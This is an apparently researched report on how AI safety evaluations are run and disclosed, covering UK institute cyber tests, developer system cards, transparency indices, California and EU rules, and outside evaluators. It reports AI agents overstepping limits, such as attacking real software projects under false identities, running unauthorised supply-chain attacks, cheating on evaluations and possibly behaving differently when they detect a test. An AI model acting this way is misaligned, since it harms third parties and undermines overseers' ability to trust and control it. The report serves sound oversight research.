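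This test also had many caveats. No human or AI security team was responding to the attack, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' own protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in setting up the network let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. That mistake weakens the claim that the models got in from outside, but if all three had the same advantage, it doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded and the older one didn't.

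### Agents that went beyond their instructions

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in late July in which seven models attempted two simulated attacks over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, for example by using false identities to try to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute counted 19 actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

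These figures do not estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the task. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way, and there was no monitoring built to catch it. The institute admitted all of this, including that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, but pointed out that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. It planned an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

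The institute then tested for this kind of behaviour in a simulation with no live targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after the testers rewrote the instructions to list exactly which systems were in scope. It often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval. The institute's main caveat was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

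A much larger simulation gave more favourable results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security firm Socket, reports that Astra drew 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, because a model may break rules less often across many tasks but more often when it has a hard hacking problem and an obvious forbidden shortcut. OpenAI recognised part of this difficulty six days after launch, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

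### What happened to the disclaimers

People who follow the institute's work have passed on its broadest disclaimer, that it does not certify models, fairly reliably. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body, told its members that the evaluations did not stamp systems as "safe" or "unsafe". Reports often included the conditions of particular tests too. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explained that in the July incident the internet was on, the filters were off and no agent had broken out of its enclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quoted a caution from an official of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, that the December results were not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

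Coverage was more likely to omit details that change the size of a finding. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) gave the time of the fastest run, although the median was almost three times as long, and the article left out the set-up error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported the error near the top. In April, the headline of Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* attributed the word "unprecedented" to the institute, whose post does not use it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quoted the institute's plea for "caution and nuance" but called the institute a "watchdog", which suggests powers it doesn't have.

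Sometimes the slant toward reassurance began inside government. In December 2025 the institute published a review of two years of testing, which its ministry, DSIT, announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The announcement stressed that safeguards were improving. Testers now needed several hours instead of minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, about 40 times as long. It also acknowledged that every system tested could still be bypassed somehow. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, repeated only the first point. Both points are accurate, but several hours of work will not put off a determined attacker, and someone who read only the headline would not know that every system tested could be bypassed.

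Developers also chose what to emphasize. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI pointed out that nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, which the institute had also named as a possible cause. Anthropic reviewed millions of its own transcripts and found no incident as serious as the four it already knew about. It said this review did not cover the UK institute's incident and promised to assess that one separately. After the December test, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. OpenAI had put the model on sale two weeks before the findings came out.

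OpenAI's reply shows how a disclaimer can reassure too much. Readers need the sentence "the testers had switched off the safeguards" so that they don't assume any customer could repeat the attack. But many readers will also take it to mean that the safeguards would have stopped the attack. The December test gave no evidence either way, because the safeguards weren't running.

### Dangerous results as advertising

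A finding that a model is good at hacking is a warning, but it is also evidence that its developer builds powerful models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to protect critical software, and that sceptics accused it of exaggerating. The AI scientist Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama". *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the institute as the independent verifier who could settle whether the model was a real step forward. The institute's April results largely supported Anthropic on that point, which gave the company credibility it could not have gained from advertising.

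Some coverage presented the warning as an achievement. The Decoder's headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, omitted that there were only two. *Claude Mythos Preview First to Pass AISI Cyber Evaluation* (2026), on the AI-generated news site gentic.news, went furthest, describing the April exercise as a critical test for "safety and alignment" and illustrating it with green check marks. The better a model does on that test, the more dangerous it is without safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian article in Punto Informatico, took the finding about unauthorised attacks as confirmation of the hacking skills OpenAI had promoted at launch. The institute's vocabulary may contribute, since it writes of models "solving" a simulation, which makes the test sound like an exam.

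This doesn't make the tests marketing. The institute's results also weakened Anthropic's claims, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the April version of Mythos Preview. The tests also had a practical use unrelated to either company's image. After the December result, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to take systems off the internet where they could and to revisit their risk assessments. Keeping the results private would have kept both good and bad publicity from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would also have left British organisations without the warning. Nobody seems to have measured whether customers or investors thought better of a developer after such a result.

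### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published six months after Bletchley, argued that the UK institute was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. It said developers could train a model on the test questions, or give the UK institute one version and sell another, a "bait-and-switch". More fundamentally, like AlgoSoc, it argued that safety depends on how people use a system, so testing a model in isolation reveals little about a product built on it. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a drug and for what, but nobody knows the equivalent for a general-purpose model.

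The remaining criticism was that companies gave access voluntarily, and the institute could neither compel access nor block a release. The authors wanted Parliament to grant both powers, along with access to training data, and to involve sector regulators in testing products in context. They called a testing regime "only meaningful" with legal powers to approve products before they reach the market.

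Some of this criticism has held up well. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and the Mythos Preview results confirm that it matters which version the testers get. The objection about context is also sound, although the institute had not ignored everyday use. In an early study it asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when a teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time when the same teenager's parents were less affluent. Such findings matter to far more people than a simulated network attack does, but testing a model this way is still very different from testing the particular system a school uses to advise its pupils.

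Testing can be useful even without the power to block a model. Developers have repaired flaws that government testers found, and the public can learn from a published result even if no official acts on it. Publishing results is also the best reply to the charge of safety-washing, which depends on holding back bad news. The institute reported Astra's 29.2%, said that it can't certify anything, and documented its own failures in an incident. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, could blame the institute for that incident because it had supplied the facts.

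However, the reply covers only what the institute publishes. Suppose its tests would find a serious fault in 60% of unsafe models and in no safe ones. If it published every fault it found, 40% of unsafe models and all safe ones would have no published fault after testing. A reader who started at even odds could then be 71% sure that a tested model with no published fault was safe. If the institute published only half of the faults, 70% of unsafe models would have none published, and she could be only 59% sure. She doesn't know which of these cases is closer to the truth, and for many models she doesn't know whether there was a test at all.

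A power to block releases would help her in a way that publication can't, because a model's presence on the market would then show that an official had been willing to allow it. The Ada Lovelace Institute was still asking for such a power in a later report, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. The power would do little without the thresholds that the UK institute had yet to settle in 2024, since an official with no stated grounds for refusing a model may never refuse one.

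## Model reports and what they leave out

Most models never appear in a published government test, so outsiders who want to know about a model's dangers have to read what its developer wrote. The leading companies' model reports can run past 100 pages, and many contain bad news about the model. But a reader who traces a conclusion back through its evidence usually reaches a point where she has to take the company's word.

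### One claim from test to conclusion

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, in which it claimed that the model could not yet do a junior AI researcher's job. This mattered because Anthropic's safety framework at the time required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The worry is that such a model could speed up AI development so much that no one could keep it safe.

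Anthropic began with automated tests of research and engineering skill, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that Anthropic no longer considered them useful for ruling out the danger. The company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them believed that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it.

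Anthropic admitted that the test scores don't support the conclusion. The 16 answers are also limited evidence. If one in ten of the relevant staff had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 19% of the time. Readers also have to trust Anthropic on how it picked the 16 and whether they felt free to give an answer that would have made trouble for their employer. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is still the opinion of a few people with a stake in the answer.

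### No report, or a late one

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI released the more capable o3 with a full report two days later. But a report would have let outsiders check the claim that GPT-4.1 added no new danger. In May 2025 OpenAI published a web page of safety scores that makes its models easier to compare but does not explain its release decisions.

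Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model, on 25 March 2025. It called the release "experimental" and within days opened it to free users of its chatbot. It published a six-page model card 22 days after the release and a fuller one on 28 April. Google explained the delay by saying it publishes a card when a model leaves the experimental stage. That might justify a delay for a small trial, but it hardly justifies one for a product open to anyone with a Google account.

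The UK institute's role was also disputed. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google told Time that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, but maintained that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute was among the model's testers. The institute could have been a tester without having the model before release, because a company can count tests done afterwards. Readers told only that the institute had tested the model would probably have assumed that it did so before release.

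Late and missing reports are common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4 of 13 developers tested their main model for risks before release and published the results at release. The four were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The index scores one flagship model per company, which for OpenAI was o3, so the missing GPT-4.1 report did not count against the company.

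### Before safeguards or after them

Readers need test results both with and without a model's safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the leading companies' documents and found that they rarely reported both. For Gemini 1.5, Google gave dangerous-capability results only for the version with safeguards. At the time, customers could retrain the model on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic did the reverse for Claude 3 and 3.5, testing a "low-refusal" version without saying how often that version refused. Meta published its weapons finding for Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, without saying which version it had tested.

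The researchers, from the non-profit FAR.AI, also showed how one-sided results can mislead. They compared OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are relevant to weapons but mild enough that the models almost never refuse them. To test the safeguards, they had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

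| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 45% | 10–15% |

The first column alone would make o1 look as risky as GPT-4o, and the second alone would make it look as risky as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 scored far higher than Gemini on the knowledge questions and would be much more dangerous if an attacker got past its safeguards. The numbers are rough. With 39 requests, the gap between 10% and 15% is about two answers, and multiple-choice knowledge is only a proxy for the ability to help make a weapon. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not as a safety assessment of any of the four models.

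Reporting has improved since, though unevenly. Wan and colleagues credited Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI with publishing evidence on how well their safeguards work, but not Google or the other nine companies. This evidence also matters more than it did. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Once a company stops claiming that its model lacks such a capability, its argument for safety depends entirely on the safeguards, and a report without evidence about them omits what readers most need.

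### Scores without a comparison

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included a chart of six chemistry and biology tests. It showed that the new model beat earlier Gemini models but not how it compared with people, which made the results hard to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published expert scores from other researchers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the test. Even so, the completed chart is far more worrying than Google's, and Google could have made it by looking up a few papers.

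The same virology test shows that a report can mislead without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one right answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they had to identify every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But readers of that report would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

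Reed and colleagues found these cases while checking three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a reporting standard called STREAM. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what an outsider needs to know about a chemical or biological test, such as the number of questions, how graders marked them and how human experts performed. It has 23 criteria when alternative items are counted together. Two of the three researchers usually graded each test separately, all three settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

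Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met for at least one test in the three reports, and another 8 were partly met. No single report came close to that total of 16. Even counting partly met criteria, the best-documented test met 5 of 19 applicable criteria in the Gemini report, 11 of 20 in the o3 report, and 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report. The three companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another.

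Every report failed the same seven criteria. None of the companies gave an example question, a full account of how it had run the tests, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed its conclusion. The study is limited because the companies could not have followed a standard that did not yet exist, all three graders had helped to write it, and it covers only one kind of test for one kind of danger. The choice of reports also makes the industry look better than it is, because some companies had published too little for the researchers to grade.

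### Conclusions that don't follow from the results

Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) that even when the companies publish evaluation results, they mostly don't explain why those results indicate safety.

His best example is OpenAI's claim about o3 and biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would put them in its "high" risk category. It reported four tests. On one, o3 scored so well that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling, and on the others o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. These results don't rule out the danger and, if anything, suggest it. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that o3 was still below the "high" threshold, without explaining how it had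 decided or what score would have put the model over it.

He found similar gaps elsewhere. OpenAI said its models could not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but one of them had solved 70% of those challenges. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered a set of biology tests valid for ruling out danger, because the model scored too well on them. Anthropic used the tests again in its Claude 4 report and left out the earlier doubt.

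One reader replied that a very high bar is sensible because current tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or to learn as it goes. A model might score very well on them and still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* partly supports this. It reviewed eight developers and found that models had quickly reached the ceiling of the public biology tests, with uncertain implications for real danger. But if high scores reveal so little, a company whose model gets them has no evidence of safety from those tests and needs to find some elsewhere.

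OpenAI soon applied its own threshold more cautiously. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as "high" risk in biology and added safeguards, although it said it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause serious harm. Stein-Perlman described the wider change that August in a post titled "AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing". Anthropic also improved. In 2026 it was open about its worn-out research tests, whereas it had been silent about the biology tests the year before. In both cases, however, the decision depended on the company's judgement.

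### How hard the testers tried

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get its best performance. They can give it better tools, clearer instructions, more computing time or more attempts. Testers who do this badly may report that a dangerous model is harmless, so readers need to know how much effort went into the test.

Different testing methods can produce very different scores. Stein-Perlman describes hacking tests that Meta ran on one of its models. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, having given its model one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. On part of a similar test, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR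 had already got 0.51 from an older Claude model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not fully explain the difference. In a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic relied on results like these when it claimed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

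He admits that he picked the worst examples, since most companies publish too little for a systematic study. A low score on a weak test can also be right by luck. He writes that Meta's model did not in fact have dangerous hacking skills, even though the tests gave no good reason to think so. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed even if testers work hard and document everything they did.

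Outside testers' reports also leave things out. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of evaluation reports, found that most did not disclose the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest or level of access to the model. Brundage and colleagues add that the public usually can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Readers can at least compare successive reports and ask why a test no longer appears.

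### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest regular measure of what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no items, from its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. For the 2025 edition, seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Two people independently scored every item and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

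The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers had deliberately made several of the others harder, so the fall does not by itself show the collapse in openness that some people have read into it. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the index, put the drop in its headline and advised caution about it near the end.

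There is better evidence that the companies became less willing to cooperate. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, and in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Some also stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index also shows that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only 4 published tests of risks at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because strong capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue. No company disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with its model's training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

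The index measures how much a company discloses, not what the disclosures show, so a model with a high score may still be unsafe. Companies can also raise their scores by putting effort into the index itself. Talking to the researchers after the first round of scoring raised their totals by almost 10 points on average.

News coverage in October 2026 was still about the 2025 edition. Outsiders can also compare models using other published results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety startup Gray Swan has begun publishing its own results on 17 benchmarks. On one, which measures how often models cheat to get a good score, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings,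 though it is also developing new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

### Which omissions the companies' reasons explain

Companies usually give three reasons for withholding details: publishing dangerous knowledge could help attackers, competitors could copy valuable methods, and public test questions stop working because they end up in the training data of later models. All three reasons are sound, and they justify keeping most weapons-related questions private. They also justify some secrecy about elicitation, since methods for getting the most out of a model are useful to attackers and competitors.

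Security concerns don't justify withholding everything about the questions or the methods. Reed and colleagues point out that a company can publish a single example with the sensitive words blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. It can also show its elicitation methods to an outside expert who publicly confirms that they were sound. Companies can sometimes discuss a sensitive subject at a safe level of detail. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for silence on other items.

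Other omissions have little to do with secrecy. Expert scores on public tests are already public, so leaving them out protects nobody, and the date of a report would not help an attacker. A company can publish a model's overall results with safeguards on and off without explaining how to defeat the safeguards. It could also say in advance which results would worry it. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a fixed cut-off, but suggest they could still name some warning signs and revise them later.

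Haste, embarrassment and fear of lawsuits explain some of these gaps better. Among the companies that declined to take part in the Transparency Index, one told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another that it did not consider itself an AI developer. These aren't necessarily bad motives. A small team rushing to meet a launch date may forget to include the human baseline. But the gap leaves readers with the same mistaken impression whatever the motive was.

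### What the law now requires

California made some of this reporting mandatory on 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk, its results, and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

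SB 53 would have made Google's delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to defend, though perhaps not impossible. The law doesn't count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, and a company might try to claim that exception for an "experimental" release. Whether OpenAI would have owed a report on GPT-4.1 depends on how much computing power went into it, which OpenAI has not published.

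The law is much weaker on content. It requires only summaries, which need not include human baselines, results with and without safeguards, or an account of elicitation. A report with every gap that Reed and colleagues found could probably comply. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. This helps readers, who otherwise couldn't tell a withheld result from a test that nobody ran.

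SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. It bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. These rules should deter outright lies, but they would be harder to use against a company that published accurate scores and drew a generous conclusion from them, since the company could say it honestly read the scores that way.

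Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining them in August 2026. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice promise to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each such model, but they have to publish a summary only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The European rules may therefore give officials the evidence that model reports lack, but outsiders may learn little more than that officials have it.

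The United States has no federal law specifically about model reports, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Since 1983 it has defined deception as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. It has already applied this definition to safety claims about AI products. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons. The same year it accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

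Those companies had made specific promises to customers about what a product did. Model reports are longer and more hedged, and few consumers read them, so it would be harder to show that a missing human baseline misled anyone deciding whether to buy. An advertisement that presented a cautious report as a plain promise of safety would be easier to challenge.

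## Outside evaluators named in company announcements

Readers who don't want to take a company's word can look for tests that somebody else ran. Governments do some of this testing, and private evaluators do much of the rest. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen such evaluators in the world. Developers treat these evaluators' work as optional. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessments as a way to "build confidence in safety claims" in appropriate contexts, which leaves the forum's members to judge which contexts those are.

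When a company names an outside evaluator in a model report, readers learn that the evaluator had some access to the model, but they may not learn whether it had enough time to find problems.

### Four business days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological catastrophes, tests how much AI models could help someone cause one. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the two organisations agreed on five business days of testing. According to NPR, SecureBio later disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its assessment and had less time than agreed, "4 business days (6 calendar days)". The disclosure also cites AEF-1, a standard that evaluators drew up for themselves, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

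Short testing windows are common. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight calendar days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects the problem to get worse. The 20-day figure is open to question because evaluators chose it, and they naturally want more time. The UK institute planned to finish a standard test in one to two weeks. SecureBio's four days were fewer than that, and its staff had to fit in both manual testing by experts and automated questions.

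OpenAI gave SecureBio's work its own section in the Astra system card. The section lists the model versions SecureBio tested, including one without safety training, and gives the main results. It contains nothing about the four days, the reduced scope or AEF-1.

OpenAI did include unwelcome results. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on its virology tests. It also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The missing information matters more for the reassuring results, because a short test can easily miss an ability but seldom detects one that isn't there. On a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, Astra scored 61.6%, against 67.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing lasted only four days, so the lower score is weak evidence that Astra is no more dangerous in this respect. SecureBio's experts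 also doubted whether the full-marks answer would work efficiently and reliably in practice, a question that more time might have settled.

On a SecureBio test of rebuilding published biological AI tools from their scientific papers, OpenAI reports that Astra reached 83% of the original tools' performance and GPT-5.6 Sol 69%, "across the same six tasks". But SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, published that summer, gives Sol's average as 82%. The two Sol figures may come from different sets of tasks or different versions of the model, but OpenAI's section doesn't explain the difference. Its readers therefore see a large improvement from Sol to Astra, while comparing the two reports suggests almost none.

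OpenAI didn't use SecureBio's name as a selling point, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the seven-point summary it published at launch, mentions "external jailbreak testing" but names no outside evaluator. SecureBio's work also let readers check one of OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology test itself and got 55.8%, close to the 57.8% SecureBio found, although the two treated refusals differently. OpenAI now runs that test in the format SecureBio recommends, which it did not do for o3.

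### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. The forum's chair is Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, advertised "a new standard for independent evaluations", presumably AEF-1. According to NPR, several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1. They include SecureBio, which helped to write it.

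In its published principles, SecureBio explains how it meets the standard:

- **Access.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in its public report.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of an assessment, but never money that depends on the results. Its public reports disclose whether it took funding and any other potential conflicts.
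- **Control.** It chooses the methods and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report first and can point out confidential business information for removal, but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings.
- **Reporting.** It discloses which versions it tested, when it had access, and whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These rules specify what a developer may do with a draft, which the UK institute left open in its methods papers. They are also why anyone knows about the four days. But they apply to evaluators and give them no power over developers. An evaluator who gets too little time can comply by reporting the shortage, and the developer can still release the model on schedule.

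The disclosure is also easy to miss because it appears in the evaluator's publications and NPR's coverage, while the company's own account may omit it. SecureBio seems to have anticipated this, since it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to keep its findings from "being taken out of context".

### What evaluators depend on

Before release, only the developer can give evaluators the access they need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator turns down a short testing window, the developer can release the model without it. SecureBio ended its GPT-5.6 Sol report by thanking OpenAI "for the opportunity to conduct pre-release testing" and looking forward to more such work. The thanks are ordinary politeness, but they also suggest that SecureBio depends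 on OpenAI for access in a way that building inspectors don't usually depend on owners.

METR has been unusually frank about its ties to AI companies. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, it said its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' computing power gave it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It said it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. It also shares a research center, Constellation, with some AI company staff, and some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. METR recently adopted a conflict of interest policy, under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias".

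A declaration like this helps readers less than it seems to, because it shows which way METR's judgement might lean but not how far. Such ties probably affect which questions an evaluator asks, and how bluntly it writes, more than they affect the scores. An outsider can check a score by running the same questions on the same model, but would find it much harder to notice that the evaluator had left a question out.

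Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety and founded the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will usually have had contact with the companies. The campaign for independent audits has such ties too. Miles Brundage spent seven years leading policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. If so, their money may encourage stricter scrutiny. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that academics and government agencies can also evaluate models.

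In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise its AI Office on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators who work under the EU's code of practice. NPR reports that European law recommends but doesn't require outside evaluation. The code also calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so a developer could argue that four days of access is appropriate.

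### Accenture inside Anthropic

In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access like that of employees. NPR describes the partnership as the field's first embedded arrangement with an outside evaluator. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such teams to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments".

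Embedding evaluators inside the company could fix much of what went wrong with SecureBio's test. Embedded evaluators don't have to finish in four days, and they can check whether staff follow the company's safety framework, which a test of a finished model can't show. They might also see how models behave in everyday use, which matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

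But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting the company's AI tools to other businesses. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Anthropic was breaking its safety commitments, those tools would presumably become harder to sell. NPR asked both companies about this conflict of interest. Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention it.

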